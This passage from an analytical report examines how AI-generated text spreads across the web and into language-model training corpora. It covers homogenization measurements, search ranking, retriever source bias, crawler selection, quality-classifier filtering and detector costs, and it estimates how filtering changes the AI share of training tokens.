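The test by Dolezal and colleagues, described earlier, is the most direct check on whether pages are becoming more alike. Across 33 monthly samples, AI share had a correlation of 0.47 with embedding similarity (p = 0.004) but no significant link with style (p = 0.17).

The AI share rose from almost nothing to about 35% during those months. Almost anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with it, whether or not AI text was the cause. The p-value also treats the months as independent, although neighbouring months probably resemble each other. A standard approximation replaces the number of months n with

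n(1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each series with its own value one month earlier. If these were 0.8 for the AI share and 0.5 for similarity, the 33 months would be worth about 14 independent ones, and the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.09. A better test would compare changes from one month to the next, or compare topics that AI text reached at different times.

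Changes in text length could also affect the result. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths. With one embedding model, the average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 words. They then studied answers on two technical question-and-answer sites, where similarity had jumped after ChatGPT's launch. When they replaced each answer with a random one of about the same length, the jump was at least as large. The answers had become longer, which was enough to produce the apparent convergence.

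Dolezal and colleagues used a safer type of embedding model, one trained to compare sentences. Liu and Shu tested two other models of this type and found that text length hardly affected one but strongly affected the other. Long pages are becoming more common in Common Crawl, so length could affect measurements of the web too. News could also make text more alike. In the Reddit data, comments from different discussions became more alike in weeks with major political events, but comments within the same discussion did not.

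The samples also include only the longest paragraph from each page, and Dolezal and colleagues discarded the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. The samples therefore exclude pages made up of lists or short paragraphs, and they cannot show whether two pages follow the same outline or repeat the same facts elsewhere.

*Future of AI Models* (2025) gives a further reason for caution. It reports that the average similarity of texts in large web collections has risen gradually for years, starting before most people used AI tools. AI text cannot explain the early part of that rise, and whatever caused it may have continued after AI tools spread.

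### What mixing alone would do

Although the AI pages that Dolezal and colleagues sampled were 33% more alike than the rest (0.0701 against 0.0526), the web as a whole would change by much less. If AI pages make up a fraction a of the total, the average similarity of two randomly chosen pages is

S = a² S_AA + 2a(1 − a) S_AH + (1 − a)² S_HH

where S_AA is the similarity between two AI pages, S_HH between two human pages, and S_AH between one of each. With a = 0.35, only 12% of pairs consist of two AI pages, while 42% consist of two human pages and 46% are mixed. If a mixed pair is as similar as two human pages, only the 12% raise the average. Overall similarity then rises from 0.0526 to 0.0547, or about 4%.

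The answer depends heavily on the average similarity of the mixed pairs, which Dolezal and colleagues do not report but which can be at most 0.0607. In a large group, average similarity equals the squared length of the group's average embedding. The average similarity between two groups therefore cannot exceed the product of the lengths of their average embeddings, which here is √(0.0701 × 0.0526), or 0.0607.

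| Similarity of an AI page to a human page | Overall similarity when 35% of pages are AI text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0607 (the maximum) | 0.0584 | +11% |
| 0.0526 (same as two human pages) | 0.0547 | +4% |
| 0.0479 | 0.0526 | None |
| 0.0450 | 0.0513 | −2.5% |

The rise could reach 11% if AI pages resemble human pages more than human pages resemble one another. If AI pages differ enough from human ones, adding them makes the web more varied, as happened in the experiment with Danish news.

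The effect also depends on the AI share. If an AI text and a human text are as similar as two human texts, similarity rises by about 2% with an AI share of 23.6%, which Visokay and colleagues estimate for all pages, and by about 8% with Graphite's figure of 50%.

Effects this small are hard to detect. A 4% rise is an increase of only 0.002. For large samples, Dolezal and colleagues estimated each month's average from up to 10,000 random pairs. If individual pairs' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, each monthly average has a random error of about 0.001, half the size of that increase.

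This calculation covers only the mixing of two kinds of text. Testing for a feedback loop would require separate figures for AI and human pages in each period, but Dolezal and colleagues give only one average for each group over the whole study.

People may still notice a change that barely affects how similar pages are in meaning on average, such as the web sounding much more cheerful. Dolezal and colleagues scored how positive pages sounded and found an average of 0.70 for AI text and 0.34 for other pages. The overall average increases in proportion to the AI share, so at a 35% share it would reach 0.47, an increase of 37%.

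### Em dashes, vocabulary and phrasing

Bestvater and colleagues counted how often some habits people associate with AI text appear in pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. Their list of AI vocabulary includes "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", but also ordinary words such as "key" and "significant".

| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
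| Em dashes | 5.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X" constructions | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

All four habits have become more common since early 2023. This is better evidence of a shared style than the test of three-character sequences, which a few extra em dashes would barely affect. But the habits spread at different times. AI vocabulary had nearly doubled by the second half of 2023, while em dashes became less common at first and rose sharply only from 2025. AI vocabulary and "not just X" declined slightly in 2026. If developers are training newer models to avoid the best-known signs of AI text, some of these habits may be temporary.

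The counts don't distinguish words written by AI from words written by people. If 35% of the pages were AI text and people still wrote as they did in early 2023, AI pages would need about 52 uses of the listed vocabulary per 10,000 words to account for the counts, more than four times the original rate. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that AI pages use the words less often than that and people have picked them up from what they read. In that case, human writing would be a less independent source of variety for later models.

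Studies of narrower collections differ on whether style or meaning is converging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined code people submitted to a platform with leaderboards. After ChatGPT's launch, many more of them followed the common programming convention of using 42 as the arbitrary starting number for random processes. The submissions became more alike in syntax, but the variety of their underlying approaches did not shrink as much. This is the reverse of the pattern that Dolezal and colleagues found on the web. Leaderboards may help explain it, since they reward people for finding a different approach but not for writing code in an unusual style.

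*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a major conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied: one measure of variety rose by 18.9% and a measure of repetition fell by 12.7%. Variation in sentence length did not change. Yet between 2021 and 2025, papers shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than in the decade before, even after the researchers removed vocabulary about AI. People choose, edit and review these papers far more carefully than most web pages, so the wider vocabulary may not extend to the web. The paper also does not count rare facts or ideas, which a collection of texts can lose while its vocabulary grows.

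## What reaches the training corpus

Even if 24% of web pages contain AI text, the AI share of a later model's training text may be quite different. Search engines influence which pages people find and build on. A crawler saves some pages and skips others, and developers then discard most of what it saved. Each step can raise or lower that share.

### AI text in search results

Search engines connect the market loop to the web loop. People link to, quote and rewrite the pages they find through search, and chatbots that search the web also draw on the results. If AI text ranks highly, it has a disproportionately large influence on new pages relative to its share of the web.

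AI text seems to rank fairly low on Google. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined English articles in the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector classified 14% of these articles as mostly AI text, but only 7% of those in first place. By Graphite's own measurements, the detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles and misses 0.6% of AI ones. Correcting for these errors lowers the two figures to about 10% and 3%.

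These shares are smaller than AI text's share of new articles by then, which was roughly half. But some of the gap may exist because Google also returns articles from before ChatGPT, and Graphite did not compare articles of the same age. Its finding that AI articles rank lower than human ones for the same search term is better evidence, although age could affect that result too.

In Bing's results for how-to questions, He and colleagues found that 13.6% of sites were mostly AI-generated, compared with 7.3% in their Common Crawl sample. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as others. An earlier version of the study, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), suggested from a similar gap that search exposes people to more AI text than random sampling would. The later paper has a simpler explanation: all the searches took place in 2025, while the crawl sample goes back to 2020,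 when there were hardly any mostly-AI sites.

AI pages may also lose an early advantage in search. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, describes an experiment with 2,000 AI articles on 20 new websites. Google indexed 71% of the pages within 36 days, and by the third month it had shown them about 526,000 times, which brought 782 clicks. Their rankings collapsed between the third and sixth months. AI writing may not have been the reason, because nobody promoted or updated the sites.

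AI-written articles seem to make up a similar share of chatbots' sources and Google's results. Graphite found that 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were AI-written. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports on a Graphite simulation in which models that relied on AI-written sources became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations.

### Source bias

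Some ranking software tends to rank AI text above human text with the same meaning, which researchers call source bias. This bias has been clearest in neural retrievers, which compute embeddings of a question and of many passages, then rank the passages by how well they match the question.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human passages with LLM versions. They weighted the passage at rank i by 1/log₂(1 + i), then subtracted the LLM passages' share of the weight in the top five from the human passages' share. A score of 0 means equal treatment, and a negative score means LLM passages ranked higher.

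Five of the retrievers were trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. Their scores were negative on every collection, though not always significantly. On MS MARCO, a widely used collection of web passages, their scores ranged from −0.020 to −0.121. At −0.121, LLM passages have 56% of the weight and human passages 44%. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results, and one strongly favoured human passages on several collections.

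To find the cause, the researchers took three retrievers that had not learned from such examples and trained them on relevance judgements. All three shifted towards LLM passages. On MS MARCO, Contriever's score fell from 0.280 to 0.012, meaning the human share of the weight dropped from 64% to just over half.

LLM text and passages that people mark as relevant both tend to be more predictable to a language model than other passages. A retriever that learns to associate predictability with relevance will tend to rank LLM text higher. But the correlation between a passage's perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable it is) and its retrieval score was only −0.02 to −0.03, so predictability alone can explain little of the ranking.

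In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated what happens as AI text accumulates. They collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions, then added 20 AI articles per question, one at a time. They ranked the documents either by matching keywords or by asking an LLM.

| AI share of available documents | AI share of top ten, keyword ranking | AI share of top ten, LLM ranking |
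|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

The accuracy of a chatbot's answers based on these results barely changed, starting at about 68% and ending at 68% with keyword ranking and 70% with LLM ranking. Someone monitoring only accuracy would not notice that most of the human sources had disappeared from the results. Yu and colleagues call this a collapse in source diversity, but they measured the AI share of the results rather than how much the documents resembled one another.

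The simulation gave AI text several advantages. The researchers told the LLM writing the articles to act as a search specialist and use distinctive keywords from the original pages. The LLM also combined information from several pages, and its articles contained the correct answer more often than the originals did (67% against 52%). When the researchers used deliberately misleading AI articles instead, these filled only 19% of the top ten results under keyword ranking and almost none under LLM ranking, even when they made up 67% of the documents.

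Real search engines can also use links and a site's reputation, which may be why AI text does worse on Google than in the simulation.

### Half the uploads, a few per cent of the plays

The music uploaded to a streaming platform can differ greatly from the music people hear there. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company press release, reports that the French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These make up more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but only 1% to 3% of plays overall. Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. At that rate, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays.

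This low share reflects Deezer's policies as well as listeners' taste. Deezer excludes AI tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists, and had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026. It also sells its detection software, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

AI music does reach many people on other services. More than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). This figure includes people with only one such track among hundreds, so AI music could still be a small share of what they listen to.

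Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that Deezer also plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months. A web crawler has no record of visits, so it can't filter out unvisited pages in the same way. A crawl therefore resembles what is uploaded to Deezer more than what people play there.

### Which pages the crawler saves

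Common Crawl cannot save the whole web, so it gives priority to well-connected domains. It ranks them by harmonic centrality, which is higher when other domains can reach a domain through fewer links. Each other domain adds 1 divided by the number of links on its shortest path to the domain being scored. If three domains link to a domain directly and four more can reach it in two links, its score is 3 + 4/2 = 5. Higher-ranked domains can have more pages saved.

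Visokay and colleagues sort domains into tiers by PageRank, a different measure of centrality, but their results still show how uneven the archive is. In August 2026, the most central tier had about 0.001% of the domains but 2.7% of the pages with enough text to analyse. On average, a domain in that tier had several thousand times as many of these pages as one in the two least central tiers, partly because large sites have more pages to save.

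Giving priority to central domains should lower the AI share of the archive, because AI text is more common on peripheral ones. A limit on pages per domain also restricts sites that publish thousands of AI articles. But the same rules leave out pages from small sites written by people, including local organisations and enthusiasts who may be the only ones writing about a subject. The crawl can therefore reduce both the amount of AI text and the coverage of uncommon subjects.

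Links are also an imperfect safeguard because domain names can change hands, and a new owner may benefit from links that people made to the old site. Of the 2,470 mostly-AI sites that He and colleagues found through Bing, about two thirds had archived pages from before 2023. A fifth of these older sites had previously been almost empty or apparently unused, and another 14% had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022.

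Common Crawl also saves a page's code without running it in a browser, so it misses text that the page loads by script. Some publishers block crawlers that collect training data. If those publishers mostly employ human writers and editors, blocking raises the share of AI-generated text in what remains.

### Cleaning and removing duplicates

Developers next remove pages that are unlikely to be useful. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this process for an openly documented family of models. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents, mostly from Common Crawl, and kept 38.7 billion, or about 15%. They removed pages with banned words in their addresses, documents that were very short or very long, documents with too much repetition or too few letters and numbers, and non-English text.

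The share of web pages that survives filtering varies between corpora. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) applied the filters of two open corpora to Common Crawl pages that had already passed a language check. FineWeb's filters kept 33.2% of the pages and C4's kept 46.8%.

These filters are mostly based on a page's form. The rules for Dolma, another open corpus, remove lines that don't end in punctuation, then reject pages with too much repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points. A chatbot's fluent paragraphs should pass easily, but its lists may not, so it is unclear whether such rules raise or lower the share of AI-generated text in the corpus.

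Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can matter almost as much. He and colleagues removed any page with more than half its text repeated elsewhere on the same site, which eliminated 24% of the pages that had passed their other filters.

A music chart counts every repeated play, but developers can remove duplicates from a training corpus. If 1,000 websites copy the same AI article, a developer can keep one copy and discard the other 999. Common deduplication methods look for shared sequences of words, so they miss articles that make the same points in different words. LLMs often produce such articles, so deduplication probably protects variety of wording better than variety of ideas.

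### What quality classifiers reward

Many developers then use a small model, called a quality classifier, to score the remaining documents. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept only the top-scoring 10%. Such a strict filter can considerably change the share of AI text if the classifier scores human and AI text differently.

Some classifiers used to filter web text for training may favour LLM writing, because LLMs helped produce the data they learned from. To build the classifier for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, developers had an LLM grade web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model to predict the grades. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the classifier for another corpus, DCLM, was trained with LLM-generated answers to instructions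 as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier with 200,000 good examples, of which an LLM wrote 190,000. Its bad examples were web pages that an LLM had graded poorly. When an LLM wrote most of the good examples and the bad ones are web pages, a classifier could partly learn to recognise LLM writing instead of quality.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style affects the scores. They instructed an LLM to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Average scores from two other classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. Between 5% and 7% of documents that had scored 2 or below now reached 3, a common threshold for inclusion.

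This change is large relative to the few documents that pass in the first place. Suppose that 10% of documents pass in their original form and still pass after rewriting, and that rewriting also gets 6% of the rejected ones through. The share that passes is then 10% + 0.06 × 90% = 15.4%, about one and a half times as high.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of LLM writing from that of Wikipedia style, because nobody wrote comparable versions by hand. Rewriting may also have removed clutter that made the originals less useful. Most AI pages on the web are not rewritten human pages, so their content may be worse. The result does show that polished presentation, which LLMs produce cheaply, can raise a document's score without adding information.

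A small comparison in *It's All Training* (2026), which ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 100 English documents from each of six corpora, supports the same conclusion. SYNTH, which consists entirely of LLM-generated text, had the highest average score, while FineWeb averaged 1.21. But SYNTH's developers designed it for training models, so it should not be taken as typical of AI text on the web.

Quality classifiers can also narrow the human part of a corpus. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared 26 subject areas and found that the usual thresholds overrepresent some of them. Science was among the highest-scoring. Much of what a classifier rejects is human writing about subjects or in styles that score poorly, so a filter that removed every AI page could still leave a less varied corpus.

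Developers with enough computing power may eventually filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl would overtake those trained on filtered versions, though this could take up to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The paper's data came from before 2023 and contained little AI text, so the projection may not hold for today's crawls.

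### Dates and detectors

The simplest way to avoid AI text is to use an old crawl. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* points out that Common Crawl keeps regular snapshots of the web, so developers can return to an earlier one if AI text overwhelms the latest. Snapshots from before ChatGPT's launch contain very little AI text, but they don't cover later events.

Dating individual pages is much harder, because most have no publication date. When a page that a person wrote in 2019 first appears in a 2026 crawl, a developer who wants to include it often cannot tell it from a new one.

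Detectors are another option, but the cheap ones miss much of the text from the newest models. At the prices He and colleagues report, checking Olmo 3's 38.7 billion filtered documents would cost about $8 million in computing with Binoculars and about $2.6 billion with Pangram, a more accurate commercial detector. A large developer could negotiate a discount or build its own detector.

Detectors also make systematic mistakes. He and colleagues found that their system flagged a human-made site containing the text of the Bible, because detectors tend to mistake text that LLMs have memorised for LLM output. Such false alarms remove familiar text. If a detector also flagged unusual human writing, such as writing by people using a second language, it would remove part of the tail that filtering was meant to protect.

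### From 24% of pages to 15% or 39% of tokens

To see how these steps combine, suppose a crawl saves a million pages, 240,000 of them AI text and 760,000 human. In one case the filters keep a smaller share of the AI pages than of the human pages, and in the other they keep a larger share. The survival rates are invented, but in both cases about a third of all pages pass the basic filters, as with FineWeb, and the classifier then keeps about a tenth of those.

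| | Filters work against AI text: AI / human | Filters favour AI text: AI / human |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | 240,000 / 760,000 | 240,000 / 760,000 |
| Share that passes cleaning and deduplication | 25% / 35% | 40% / 30% |
| Share of the rest that passes the classifier | 10% / 10% | 13.5% / 9% |
| Pages left | 6,000 / 26,600 | 12,960 / 20,520 |
| Tokens per page | 800 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
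| AI share of tokens | 15% | 39% |

In the first case, the classifier is equally likely to pass AI and human pages, but the AI pages are a fifth shorter. On one website that He and colleagues describe, the median post shrank by a similar proportion, from 474 words to 373, after the site apparently switched to AI text. In the second case, the classifier is one and a half times as likely to pass an AI page as a human one, the same ratio as in the earlier calculation about rewritten documents.

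The same result follows from multiplying odds. Let a be the AI share of pages, and let K be the product of the AI-to-human ratios at each step, including the ratio of page lengths. The AI share w of tokens satisfies

w / (1 − w) = K × a / (1 − a)

In the first case, K = (25/35) × 1 × 0.8 = 0.57. In the second, K = (40/30) × 1.5 × 1 = 2. When K is 1, filtering doesn't change the AI share, no matter how many pages it removes.

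Developers also combine a new crawl with older material. If this crawl supplies a third of the training tokens and the rest comes from books and old crawls without AI text, the AI shares fall to 5% and 13%. Repeating favoured sources can lower them further, as long as those sources remain mostly human-written. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it used the Wikipedia text more than three times on average, but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

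These differences matter for the forecast because independent human writing limits how much of its share a rare form can lose. If models were trained only on the latest text, a rare form could lose at most 15% of its share in the first case and 39% in the second. These limits apply if the filters treat rare and common human forms alike, but a strict quality classifier may not.

### Synthetic text that developers make on purpose

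AI text enters a corpus through web pages, but developers also add synthetic text that they generate deliberately. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* lists Llama 3.1, Phi 3 and Claude 3 among the model families trained on synthetic text. One reason for using it is a possible shortage of human text. *Communications of the ACM* cites a forecast by the research institute Epoch AI that developers would run out of new text between 2026 and 2032.

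Synthetic text ranges from textbooks to worked solutions. Cosmopedia, the source of GneissWeb's AI-written examples, contains textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by the LLM Mixtral. Each SYNTH document consists of a question, reasoning and an answer. Other developers use an LLM to rewrite web pages that have passed a quality filter.

Developers know which model wrote this text and what it was asked to do. They can check mathematics or code before using it, and measure how varied the text is. They can also base each document on a different source, which adds facts the model would not have mentioned by itself. They usually have none of this information about AI text from a web crawl, and its publisher may have cared only about attracting visitors.

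A more controlled corpus is not necessarily more varied. A single model may write a large part of a synthetic corpus, whereas many models and people contribute to the web. Filtering can narrow the text further. In experiments that Yunzhen Feng of New York University described to Communications of the ACM, an LLM rates its own output by how confident it was in its choice of words, and researchers discard the text with low ratings. This may remove errors, but it also favours text to which the model already assigns a high probability, a form of sharpening.

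A corpus can contain more synthetic text that the developer added deliberately than AI text collected unintentionally from the web. If deliberately added text makes up 20% of a corpus, and AI text makes up 15% of the remaining web text, the total AI share is 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 32%. The developer chose to add nearly two thirds of that AI text.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, could also make models more alike, even if nobody published any AI text on the web. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) cites a September 2026 advisory in which US agencies accuse China-based AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones.

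### Comparing old and new crawls

The most direct way to test whether AI text on the web harms later models is to train the same model on crawls from different years. In 2024, the FineWeb team at Hugging Face did this on a small scale. They trained separate models on equal amounts of text from each Common Crawl snapshot and tested them on standard benchmarks.

Models trained on the latest snapshots were among the better ones, even though words associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve", had become much more common in those snapshots. The team concluded that AI text was at least not doing drastic harm, but cautioned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

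This result is evidence against a rapid decline in quality, but it is weak evidence about variety because the benchmarks mostly measured whether models chose correct answers. A model could score well and still use the same metaphor every time. Snapshots also differ in which sites they include, so other improvements might have concealed some harm from AI text. The web also contained much less AI text in early 2024 than it does now.

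*Frontier models need only one text* cites a 2026 paper on scaling laws for AI-generated web text and how much an AI token is worth. Even a precise estimate of that worth in terms of prediction error would not settle whether AI text will make the web more uniform, since a model can lose rare forms and still predict ordinary text well.

To test the forecast, researchers would need to train a model on each crawl, keeping the amount of text, the filters and the mix of subjects constant, and compare how many different claims, phrases and ideas the models produce. They would also have to train models on only the human-written part of each crawl, to separate the effect of AI text from changes in what people write about.

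### What laboratories do not disclose

The documented filters come mostly from open corpora, and leading laboratories may use different ones. Diyi Yang of Stanford told Communications of the ACM that research on model collapse and diversity is scarce partly because the training dynamics and intermediate versions of large models are often not public. Companies that describe their methods may still leave out relevant details. Meta, for example, said it used a quality classifier for Llama 3 but did not release details of how it trained the classifier.

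Laboratories generally don't publish full lists of their sources, the share of tokens from each year's crawl, or how often they repeat each source. They also usually don't report how much synthetic text they add, whether they filter AI text out of their web data, or how many human-written pages that filtering removes. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate K for a commercial model or tell whether it is above or below 1. A laboratory could report the AI share of its web text before and after filtering without releasing the text itself.
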